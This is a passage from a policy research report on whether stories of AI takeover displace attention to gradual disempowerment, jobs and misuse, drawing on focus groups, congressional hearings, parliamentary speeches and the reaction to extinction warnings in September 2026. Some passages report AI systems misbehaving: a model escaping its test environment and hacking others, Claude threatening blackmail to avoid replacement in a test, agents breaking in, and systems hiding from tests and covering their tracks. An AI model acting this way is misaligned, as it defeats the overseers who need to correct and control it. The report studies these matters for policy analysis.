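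Takeover, however, has no real examples. People know it from *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect this makes them think of it as fiction. Google searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly around the one-sentence statement of May 2023 and have otherwise stayed very low. Searches for AI and suicide jumped far higher in August 2025, when newspapers reported the death of a 16-year-old Californian, and searches for AI regulation rose at the same time.

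A real incident can make the takeover story more credible to audiences. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which Americans reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which conservatives found unconvincing. In August the researchers replaced these with an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer saw catastrophic risk as scaremongering, and they began to bring up science-fiction films unprompted.

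Engagious was looking for a script that would win support for safety rules, and it had no control group. It also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the incident may not explain the whole change. Still, the availability heuristic would predict such a change once people have a real case to remember.

Drama also differs from what psychologists call vividness, which often depends on focusing on a single person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment, led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people in the US, the UK and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk. Some stories followed an individual victim, and others described the same problem with statistics. All of them raised concern, but those with a victim raised it more, and readers rated them as more vivid. The most compelling was an invented story about someone harmed by a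 nerve agent that AI had designed. A catastrophe that hasn't happened can therefore move people if the story follows one victim. Extinction is usually described with a number, and everyone is a victim at once.

People who accept that AI is dangerous may still not worry about it day to day. Noah Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* cites a 2023 survey by the research group Rethink Priorities. In that survey, 22% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, yet an estimated 72% of adults worried about AI little or not at all in their daily lives.

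Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find it hard to relate to events unlike anything in their lives, and underestimate exponential growth. If an AI system's abilities doubled every six months, they would increase about a thousandfold in five years, and readers who expect steady progress would find that absurd. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and the team acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

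Research on climate change gives some support to the second explanation. Sinclair (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, compared ways to encourage people to act. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *Many people believe climate change is happening but most don't act* (2025), the most effective was having them imagine a future involving themselves and people close to them.

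Fatalism may be another obstacle, since people who think nothing can stop a disaster have no reason to sign a petition against it. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) recommends clearly separating AI from human intelligence, partly because this reduces fatalism and fear, and naming the people who design and use AI. Takeover stories tend to do the opposite, presenting the machine as having a mind and making it the main character.

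It may still be possible to persuade people about superintelligence by explaining it rather than using a slogan. In Wilson's own pilot study, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risk after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, and 56% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. However, participants rated the change in their own views just after reading, which makes an effect easier to find.

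### The missing test of gradual erosion

These experiments all compared takeover stories with harms that people can already see, such as bias, job losses and data centres, so none measured how a takeover story affects concern about gradual erosion. Some of these harms could be early stages of gradual erosion, but a person can worry about losing a job without wondering why governments would listen to citizens whose work they no longer need.

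Engagious came closest to testing a gradual-erosion message. Its July script warned that AI is making people dumber, and participants were unimpressed because they didn't think it was happening to them. Its August script, which said that AI is dehumanizing, did much better. The July reaction is discouraging for anyone trying to explain gradual disempowerment, since people who rely on AI a little more each year may always feel that the danger applies to someone else.

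A direct test would need four groups of readers. One would get a neutral article about AI, one a takeover story, one a gradual-erosion story, and one both stories in random order. For a fair comparison, both stories could follow the same nurse. In the takeover story, she lives through the week AI systems seize the power grid. In the erosion story, her hospital, union and town council stop needing her over 20 years. The researchers would also have to check that readers found the two stories equally vivid.

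Each participant would then receive $10 to keep or give away, dividing any donation among charities working on takeover, gradual erosion, misuse and present harms. Crowding out would be relative if readers of the takeover story gave gradual erosion a smaller share than the neutral group did but the same number of dollars, and absolute if they gave it fewer dollars. Asking the same people again a month later would show whether the effect lasted. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups. The Zurich team recruited more people than that.

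Even that would test only the effect of one short reading. Years of repeated warnings could gradually displace other concerns, or people could get used to them and stop reacting.

It would also test ordinary citizens, who don't decide how to spend a foundation's budget. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that people in AI safety are unusual because warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. If so, the takeover story may have its strongest effect on the people who choose research projects and advise funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, similarly treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

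Researchers have begun to test specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read one of four passages, including a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The study aimed to compare their reactions to arguments for AI safety and was not designed to test whether they then cared less about other concerns.

Legislators and grantmakers are harder to study because there are few of them. With 100 legislative staff in each of two groups, an experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, four times the minimum in the test of citizens. The staff's answers also wouldn't show how they used a committee's time. Transcripts of hearings are better evidence of that.

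## What legislators heard and said, 2023 to mid-2026

In the hearings described here, each member had five or seven minutes for questions, so asking about rogue machines left less time for deepfakes or unemployment. The transcripts show that members who heard a warning often turned it into one about something that already worried them.

### Two Senate hearings in 2023

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee began a series of hearings on AI. According to the committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chair, Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a speech about disinformation and inequality in what seemed to be his own voice. Software had cloned the voice, and ChatGPT had written the words. Blumenthal then listed harms such as housing discrimination, harassment of women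 and impersonation fraud, and said that "perhaps the biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

In their opening statements, none of the three witnesses described AI systems taking control. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of "serious risks" without saying what they were. Christina Montgomery of IBM mentioned bias, misinformation and misuse, and called AI "just a tool". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, gave the longest list of risks. He expected outsiders to use AI to affect elections, insiders to manipulate markets and criminals to create "counterfeit people". He described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment, citing a newspaper article that didn't exist. He also said competition over search engines had pushed Google's parent company to rush out products.

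Blumenthal brought up extinction. He read out a remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and added that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman replied about jobs, saying that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it would eliminate some jobs, and that better ones would follow. Marcus then pointed out that unemployment probably wasn't Altman's worst fear, and that Altman still hadn't said what was. Altman, who signed the extinction statement two weeks later, answered that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways.

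A senator with a sentence about the end of humanity in front of him took it to be about employment. Critics of takeover stories fear the reverse, that talk of human extinction will draw legislators' attention away from problems such as job loss.

The other senators mostly asked about harms voters would recognise. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, cited research in which a language model predicted people's survey answers from the media they followed. He asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such predictions to steer voters. Amy Klobuchar had asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long queues at a polling place in Minnesota, and the draft sent voters to an invented address. Marsha Blackburn asked how artists like Garth Brooks would be paid when a program wrote songs in their style. Lindsey Graham asked whether a drone could select its own target.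 Altman said it could, but nobody should allow it.

On 25 July the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and two leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In his opening statement, published as *AI Regulation*, Russell (2023) asked "how do we maintain power, forever" over entities that will become more powerful than us. He reminded the senators of Alan Turing's 1951 warning that machines would take control. He compared humanity's reaction to sending an out-of-office reply to an email from aliens announcing their arrival.

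Bengio mentioned discrimination and disinformation but was more worried about losing control of superhuman AI. He guessed that good regulation could make a rogue system about a hundred times less likely. Amodei divided the risks by when they would arrive: bias and misinformation now, misuse of AI for science within a few years, and threats from autonomous models later. He spent most of his opening statement on the second group. He said AI tools could already supply some of the missing knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and might supply all of it in two or three years.

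The table applies this report's classification rule to what each witness said in opening.

| Witness | Main dangers named | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Altman (May) | Unspecified "serious risks" | None |
| Montgomery (May) | Bias, misinformation, misuse | Misuse; the rest fall outside the four labels |
| Marcus (May) | Manipulated elections and markets; false or harmful answers; rushed products | Misuse; accidents, which fall outside the four labels; structural risk |
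| Amodei (July) | Biological attacks; later, autonomous models | Misuse; sudden takeover, briefly |
| Bengio (July) | Malicious users; loss of control of superhuman AI | Misuse; sudden takeover |
| Russell (July) | Machines more powerful than humans | Sudden takeover |

The takeover labels fit only loosely, because neither Bengio nor Russell said how quickly humans would lose control. Russell's "forever" could equally describe a slow decline. But their remedies suggest they were thinking of an AI system that escapes. Russell wanted a kill switch for systems that copied themselves or broke into other computers, and Bengio wanted secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI.

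Blumenthal's examples had changed too. Ten weeks earlier, he had called unemployment his biggest nightmare. Now he said that superhuman AI made him think of a system that could decide on its own to create a pandemic virus, choose the next president or contaminate Washington's water supply.

This looks like crowding out in a single senator, but the extinction statement had come out in the meantime and the subcommittee had invited different witnesses. He may also have been addressing the experts in front of him. His proposals changed less than his examples did. In May he wanted testing, transparency and limits on the riskiest uses of AI, and in July he also wanted a licensing system. Most of these measures would help against fraud as well as rogue machines.

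Hawley kept to his own priorities, which were workers, children, consumers and national security. The July hearing included talk of rogue AI, but its official record, the U.S. Senate's *Oversight of A.I*, also lists a *Wall Street Journal* article he submitted about a present harm, the toll that cleaning up ChatGPT had taken on human workers.

### Takeover and the race with China

Russell told the July hearing that people had slightly overstated the threat from China and that its developers were mostly building inferior copies of American systems. By 2025, competition with China had become a standard argument in Washington against strict rules. Altman agreed with Graham in May 2023 that a new agency should license powerful AI and be able to revoke licences, but in May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's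 lead.

On 25 June 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing at which the takeover story and the rivalry with China became hard to separate. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, opening with talk of a new Cold War. Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, then showed pictures and videos, including a paralysed woman whom AI had helped to speak again, a chatbot that approved of a teenager's wish to get rid of his parents, and a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, before playing a clip from *The Matrix*.

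Krishnamoorthi said the film showed the last humans fighting "a rogue AI army". He described the army as a form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches human abilities and can act without human intervention. He then said that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI, "which will inevitably seek to surveil and suppress us". It isn't clear whether he expected the machines or the Chinese government to do this. Under the classification rule, the film shows a sudden takeover, while a government using AI to control people is misuse. He also said that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until they knew it was safe, and announced a bill called the AGI Safety Act.

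Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who had helped to set up the Pentagon's AI centre, tried to keep the two dangers apart. He told the committee that America was in two races: the familiar contest with China for economic and military advantage, and the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time". But he, too, soon combined them. He said a crisis could follow if any country built superintelligence, particularly a hostile one like China. Such systems could destroy power grids or create incurable viruses "in the wrong hands and without guardrails", a phrase that covers both misuse and loss of control.

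Beall had prepared a stronger speech, in which he said the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" and might require a treaty. He instead told the committee that there "could be room for a discussion" with China about guardrails. He may have softened his message because a treaty with Beijing would have been hard to sell to the committee.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the most concrete evidence. In an experiment set at a fictional company, Anthropic's model Claude received information that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs, it threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every other major laboratory behaved similarly in tests, but that nobody had yet seen this in the real world. He concluded, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

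Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies study this behaviour and publish the results, whereas nobody would know if a Chinese model behaved this way. Dunn said he was not sure he felt "a lot better", and his unease was reasonable, since the model that had attempted blackmail was American.

Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, took the question of control further than anyone else. She asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their AI systems, and whether that could affect the whole world even if America kept control of its own. She also asked whether a loss of control by any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI that every nation would have to deal with. If so, China could be a victim of the same accident as well as a rival, and developing advanced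 AI first would not protect America. She had run out of time, so she asked for written answers and the chair moved on.

Tying takeover to China also changed what people thought should be done about it. Those who feared Chinese AI had a reason to build American AI faster, rather than slow development everywhere as a fear of AI itself would suggest. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether too much attention to safety could cost America the race. "Absolutely," said Thomas Mahnken, a defence analyst, who feared that Americans would worry too much about everything that could go wrong. Clark disagreed, comparing safety to airbags and seat belts, which help to sell cars. He later argued for caution as a way to win, saying that companies had to make automated AI research safe "or else, you will lose the race".

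The newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said lawmakers had shown an awareness that would have been unthinkable a few months before, although the hearing was mainly about beating China. The transcript supports both points. Of the 14 members who asked questions, four asked about AI systems turning on people or escaping their control: Krishnamoorthi, Dunn, Tokuda and Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Three, including Tokuda, asked about lost jobs. Almost everyone talked about China, chips or electricity. If any subject was displacing the others, it was China, but that is to be expected from a committee created to deal with China.

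### A rough survey of Congress

The blog post *What Washington Says About AGI* used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress. Another model, GPT-4o, then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how worried they were about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. Roughly 20 members appeared to take AGI seriously. Claude found no substantial statement on AI for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

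The post names 21 people as taking AGI seriously, but describes seven of them as mostly or only concerned with winning the race against China. One of the seven, Nancy Mace of South Carolina, said that if America fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Members of both parties brought up China when they talked about AI, and the most conservative were the most likely to talk only about China. This is better evidence than the June hearing that rivalry with China dominates discussion of AI, because most members of Congress don't sit on a committee about China.

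The figures are rough. Language models are unreliable at rating things on a scale, and the author calls the scores noisy. To reduce the noise, the author averaged over all of GPT-4o's likely scores instead of using only the most likely one, then spot-checked the results and verified the quotations in the post. A member counted as silent may have said something that the search missed. Tokuda's place on the list rests on very few statements. As a commenter who works in politics pointed out, legislators can say they're concerned about a problem and still vote against every bill that addresses it.

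The survey also doesn't distinguish concern about takeover from concern about gradual erosion. Its score for existential risk measured whether a politician saw AI as a danger to humanity, so someone worried about slow disempowerment could score as highly as someone worried about a sudden takeover. It does show that few members of Congress had publicly adopted either story. Takeover is therefore unlikely to have displaced much else from the agenda of Congress as a whole, though it could have done so on particular committees.

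Some of those few also raise other harms. The post says Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, focuses more on lost jobs and spiritual effects than on safety. It lists Senator Bernie Sanders among those who take AGI and its dangers seriously. In October 2025 Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, and a few months later he and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres. Both senators' positions are consistent with the view that worry about one AI risk increases worry about others.

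### Jobs in 33 parliaments

*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), a much larger study, opens with the report and bill from Sanders. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United Kingdom, Germany, India and Japan, between January 2023 and April 2026. They found 19,411 that mentioned AI or automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that connected the technology to work. The model's decisions about which speeches to include matched a human coder's 97.8% of the time.

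In those 5,317 speeches, fear of losing jobs and income made up 53.1% of the content about threats. Control over workers, such as algorithmic surveillance, made up 19.5%. Another 14.8% was about falling behind in the AI economy, and the remaining 12.5% was about skills gaps.

The analysis included speeches about superintelligence, deepfakes or biological weapons only if they also discussed work, so the first figure doesn't show that jobs dominate what parliaments fear about AI. The figure is also less firm than the others in the study. Chueri and Törnberg used software to group summaries of the speeches by similarity, then named the groups themselves, and they describe this part as exploratory.

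AI's share of all parliamentary speeches rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026, and the share of AI speeches that were about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about two in every thousand to nearly six. Parliamentary attention to jobs grew during the same years in which takeover stories became prominent, though jobs might have received even more attention without those stories. About two-thirds of the AI speeches in 2026 were about something other than work, and the study doesn't divide them by type of risk.

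Politicians who saw AI as a threat to workers did not usually propose compensating those who lost out. Across all the speeches on AI and work, compensation made up 2.3% of the responses speakers suggested, while investment and help with adopting AI made up 55.2%. A British Labour speech from 2025, typical of the middle ground, accepted that AI would displace workers and offered training and support for people changing jobs. In Germany, the left-wing party Die Linke called for public rules on how employers use the technology.

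Views of AI differed greatly by party. Around nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view described AI as a threat to work, while conservative and radical-right parties mostly described it as an opportunity. Parties in government were also more optimistic than those in opposition. These disagreements have more to do with older arguments about labour and business than with whether politicians are aware of superintelligence.

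### Gradual erosion in passing

Nobody at the June 2025 hearing used the phrase "gradual disempowerment", although the paper by Kulveit and colleagues had been out for five months. But parts of its argument came up there, and had come up in 2023, usually in a sentence or two that nobody pursued.

In May 2023 Altman raised a worry about dependence, telling Blumenthal that as models improved, users might apply "less and less of their own discriminating thought process". He then said that users were more capable than people often assumed, and the conversation moved on.

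Concentration of power came up more often. At the July hearing, Hawley asked his colleagues to imagine a world in which one, two or three corporations controlled AI and were "basically governments unto themselves". Bengio wanted several countries to share research on defences against rogue AI, partly in case one of their governments stopped being democratic. Russell predicted that AI would produce most of America's economic output, and used this to argue for a regulatory agency. For Kulveit and colleagues, the same prediction would raise the question of why the economy should go on serving people.

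Beall came closest to the full argument, at the end of the June 2025 hearing. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, had asked what to do about unemployment among young graduates. Clark recommended collecting more data, and Khanna asked if anyone had other ideas. Beall said he worried about a future in which people were "not just unemployed, but they are unemployable". He said this would break the free market, and that promising everyone a basic income led to "the gulag". Khanna thanked him, and the chair closed the hearing. Kulveit and colleagues express the same worry about basic income in calmer language.

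Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read all 18 reports that US state committees on AI had published. They recorded which risks each report mentioned, even briefly, and compared these with a catalogue of risks drawn from 65 documents, most of them academic. The table gives some of their results, each with the closest label under this report's rule.

| Risk | Closest label | State reports | Academic catalogue |
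|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | Sudden takeover | 0% | 48% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | Gradual erosion | 5% | 33% |
| Devaluation of human effort | Gradual erosion | 11% | 35% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | Structural risk | 16% | 41% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | Structural risk | 44% | 41% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | Misuse | 16% | 57% |
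| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Misuse | 50% | 51% |

Because there were only 18 reports, the 5% is a single report and the 16% is three. (The study's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but no whole number of reports out of 18 comes to 13%.) The differences on AI's own goals, human agency, and cyberattacks and weapons were statistically significant, but the difference on concentration of power was not. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the states, since the documents in the catalogue were written to list risks and the committees had other work to do.

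Five of the 18 reports warned about people relying too much on AI or using it unsafely, nearly the same share as in the catalogue. A doctor who trusts a faulty AI diagnosis, for example, makes an individual mistake that better training might correct. Only one report raised the broader possibility that people would lose agency.

The reports almost completely neglected gradual erosion, even though none of them mentioned AI pursuing its own goals. This counts against the claim that takeover stories crowd out gradual erosion, since takeover can't have used up space in the reports. Takeover stories could still have had an effect earlier, by drawing away researchers who would otherwise have studied gradual erosion and advised the states. But a third of the documents in the catalogue discussed the loss of human agency, so committees looking for the subject could have found it.

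The committees' purposes and guests explain the gap more simply. Eleven of the 18 wanted to use AI for economic growth, and ten wanted to use it to improve government services. Migineishvili and colleagues scored how thoroughly the reports discussed benefits and risks in each field. For government services, benefits scored 30 out of a possible 36 and risks scored 21. The reports mentioned no risks in farming. They also tended to treat AI as unstoppable, much as Leach found senators doing. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. Whether or not anyone mentions films like *The Matrix*, a committee that mostly asks companies how to use AI is unlikely to hear much about citizens losing their influence.

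## The extinction warnings of September 2026 and what followed

In September 2026 a warning that AI could kill everyone reached far more people than any hearing in Congress had. The aftermath is the closest thing so far to a natural experiment on whether takeover stories crowd out other AI risks, because the warning suddenly exposed legislators to one story about AI, and they left records from before and after it. If crowding out occurs, legislators should have paid less attention to jobs, child safety, data centres and the concentration of power in the following weeks.

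### A resignation and a reply

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit Anthropic, where he had worked as a researcher for four months. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that the post received more than 110 million views.

Researchers had left AI companies with warnings before, but this warning spread further, partly because Evan Hubinger, who still led Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for the problem (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Some people suspected the company of using fear as marketing shortly before it sold shares to the public,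 although such estimates had circulated among researchers for years and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had given a figure of 10% to 20%.

Axios explained researchers' fears by describing people using AI to make biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, systems that deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI that improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Under this report's rule, the first is misuse and the other two belong to the sudden-takeover story, so the list didn't include gradual erosion. Even Paul Christiano, whose 2019 post is the usual starting point for the gradual-erosion story, wrote that week about permanently losing control of superintelligence, after which "most people could die".

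### Four weeks of reaction

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had already co-sponsored a bill on shutting down dangerous systems, asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". President Trump said he had no such concerns (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules*).

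House leaders did not change their plans. The House had four working days left before a six-week election recess, and Speaker Mike Johnson intended to use part of that time for a bill on data centres. One senior Democrat told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

On 16 September Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. Stan (2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*) lists the speakers as Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer. Nobody from a leading AI company was due to speak. Tegmark said afterwards that concern was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). He wanted an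 AI regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with the White House that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as light and its reference to future laws as vague. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also backed the rapid expansion of data centres that day despite local opposition, and planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

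### What Kokotajlo told the Senate

The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Daniel Kokotajlo, who had co-written *AI 2027*, published his opening statement as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He said OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to automate AI research, and guessed there was about a 50% chance that a company would succeed by the end of 2028. People would then, he said, be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the AI's own explanations of what it was doing.

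Kokotajlo gave three reasons why developers would find it harder to notice a system with the wrong goals: AI systems increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to cover their tracks. The agents involved in the summer's break-in had received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests.

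This is mainly a takeover story, but the years in which people stop understanding their own companies would also fit a gradual-erosion story. Kokotajlo, though, aimed his remedies at the race to automate research. He wanted companies to be much more open and to cut the share of computing power they spend on AI research from around half to, for example, 10%. The rest could go to safety research and cheaper products. Cheaper products could also replace human work sooner, which would concern someone worried about gradual disempowerment.

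*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes testimony from the other witnesses that went beyond the hearing's title. Paul Ohm, a law professor, proposed strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove intent. Kurt Gaudette, from the industrial security firm Dragos, described an attacker who used AI against a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. He added that many small American utilities lack the staff and money to monitor their networks. His evidence concerned misuse, and his remedies would help against human criminals as well as rogue software.

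Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chair, raised compensation, saying of AI developers that "if you break it, you pay for it". He had shown a similar interest in consumers in 2023. Although none of the five witnesses Liu quotes worked for an AI developer, senators also discussed China. Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that America would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts its own internet so severely, would let AI agents operate unchecked.

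### The New York hearing

On 5 October the New York City Council summoned Kokotajlo again, this time by subpoena. Coxon came voluntarily and said humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on its current path. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that the hearing was the first before the full 51-member council since 2022. Speaker Julie Menin had called it to consider a package of AI bills.

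The third former insider, Alex Turner, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three but spent much of his testimony on another danger, what governments might do with AI. He had left Google DeepMind in June because Google signed a contract with the Pentagon that, he said, placed no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". Turner had sent the company's leaders 25 pages of suggested contract terms and oversight measures, but Google signed before the leaders had finished assessing them.

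### What the responses would do

Members of Congress proposed several responses, though two of the main bills were already public when Coxon resigned.

| Response | When it became public | Risks it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July | Sudden takeover and other catastrophic failures |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 3 September | Sudden takeover; indirectly, gradual erosion |
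| Safety bill by Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune | 10 September, in press reports | Risks from AI systems, not yet specified |
| AI select committee | Week of 8 September | Potentially all of them |
| White House accord | 29 September | Loss of control and security failures |

The kill-switch bill, from Ted Lieu and Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in an emergency, including a loss of control over a system. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports maximum fines of $2 million a day for a company without a working switch and $20 million a day for one that ignores an order.

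An off switch is useful only if somebody notices the danger in time, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover its agents' break-in, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The switch would be even less useful against gradual erosion, because no single emergency would justify an order to use it, and a country that depended on AI for most of its work might be unable to cope without it.

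Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways, one of which covers systems able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Although this definition uses the word "disempowerment", it describes takeover, since gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI system with a plan.

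The other definition covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, whatever their aims. Such systems could make human work unnecessary, so banning them would also slow gradual erosion, at least in the economy. The ban would do less about existing systems, unless the new agency interpreted "broad range" loosely.

House Democrats wanted a select committee with subpoena power, which could look at any of these risks. The senior Democrat who dismissed Coxon's prediction still supported the idea, because it would save staff from having to learn about AI themselves. Other committees could then spend less time on AI, but jobs and surveillance could be left to a committee that preferred to talk about superintelligence. Some members also worried that it would clash with existing committees.

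Of the federal responses in the table, only the accord had clearly been adopted by early December. It was voluntary, and Basu describes it as making industry self-regulation Washington's formal answer to the recent safety failures. There is no sign that Congress had passed the kill-switch bill, the ban or the bipartisan safety bill by then. House Democrats had planned the select committee for the next Congress, which meets in January 2027.

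This result fits the view that interests set the agenda. The warnings led to demands for a ban, but the government adopted promises that the companies were willing to sign. OpenAI's behaviour fits that view less neatly, because it was also lobbying Congress for mandatory safety rules. A company might do that out of concern about safety, or because it expected to influence the rules and wanted to avoid a different law in every state.

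### Signs of displacement

Legislators' work before and after 8 September offers some evidence that jobs became a lower priority, but little evidence that data centres did.

| Subject | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | April package including support for workers; June Senate hearing; August request for hearings | Not the main subject of any response in Congress |
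| Data centres | March bill to halt construction | House bill due on the floor; Trump's support for expansion |
| Concentration of power | Attack on "AI oligarchs" in the 3 September announcement of the ban | Formal launch of the same bill |
| Cyberattacks using AI | June House hearing | Part of the 30 September hearing |
| Loss of control | July Senate hearing; kill-switch bill | Senate briefing; 30 September hearing |

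The April package combined more than 20 proposals, on subjects from technical standards to help for small businesses (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026). In June the Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on AI and the "American Dream", where Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, described risks to the economy and the public (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). The September responses include nothing comparable on jobs.

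But those responses are a biased sample. Legislators responding to a warning about extinction will naturally talk about extinction, and the sample would miss a hearing on wages that went ahead as planned. On 15 September, for instance, the House Science Committee was due to hold an ordinary session on technology for predicting disasters, with two AI companies among the witnesses (House Science Committee Democrats, *Innovation in Disaster Prevention*, 2026). A fair count would cover every committee's calendar, including hearings that members cancelled or postponed. These examples don't allow a comparison on child safety, because none of them, before or after, was mainly about children.

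On 10 August, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked for hearings on both the summer's break-ins and the threat to millions of jobs. On 3 September, Casar and Sanders announced their ban in a press release about superintelligence that didn't mention jobs. This looks like displacement, but it happened five days before Coxon's post, so the post can't have caused it. The omission may also reflect the press release's purpose, which was narrower than that of a request for hearings.

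Sanders had also used fear of catastrophe to support action on a more ordinary problem. His March bill to stop data-centre construction, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens its findings with experts' warnings of catastrophic consequences from AI. Johnson showed no interest in a broader AI law after the extinction warnings, but he kept his data-centre bill on the schedule, with voters still angry about electricity bills.

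Gradual erosion got some attention in October, when CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced its audience to gradual disempowerment. The reporter was on a fellowship from a nonprofit that supports AI journalism. The title suggests that CBS expected few readers to know the idea. The September panic may have made editors more interested in other ways AI could go wrong, as the complements view predicts, or the reporter may have already been working on the story. It was also only one article, compared with weeks of coverage of extinction.

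### What else could have caused the response

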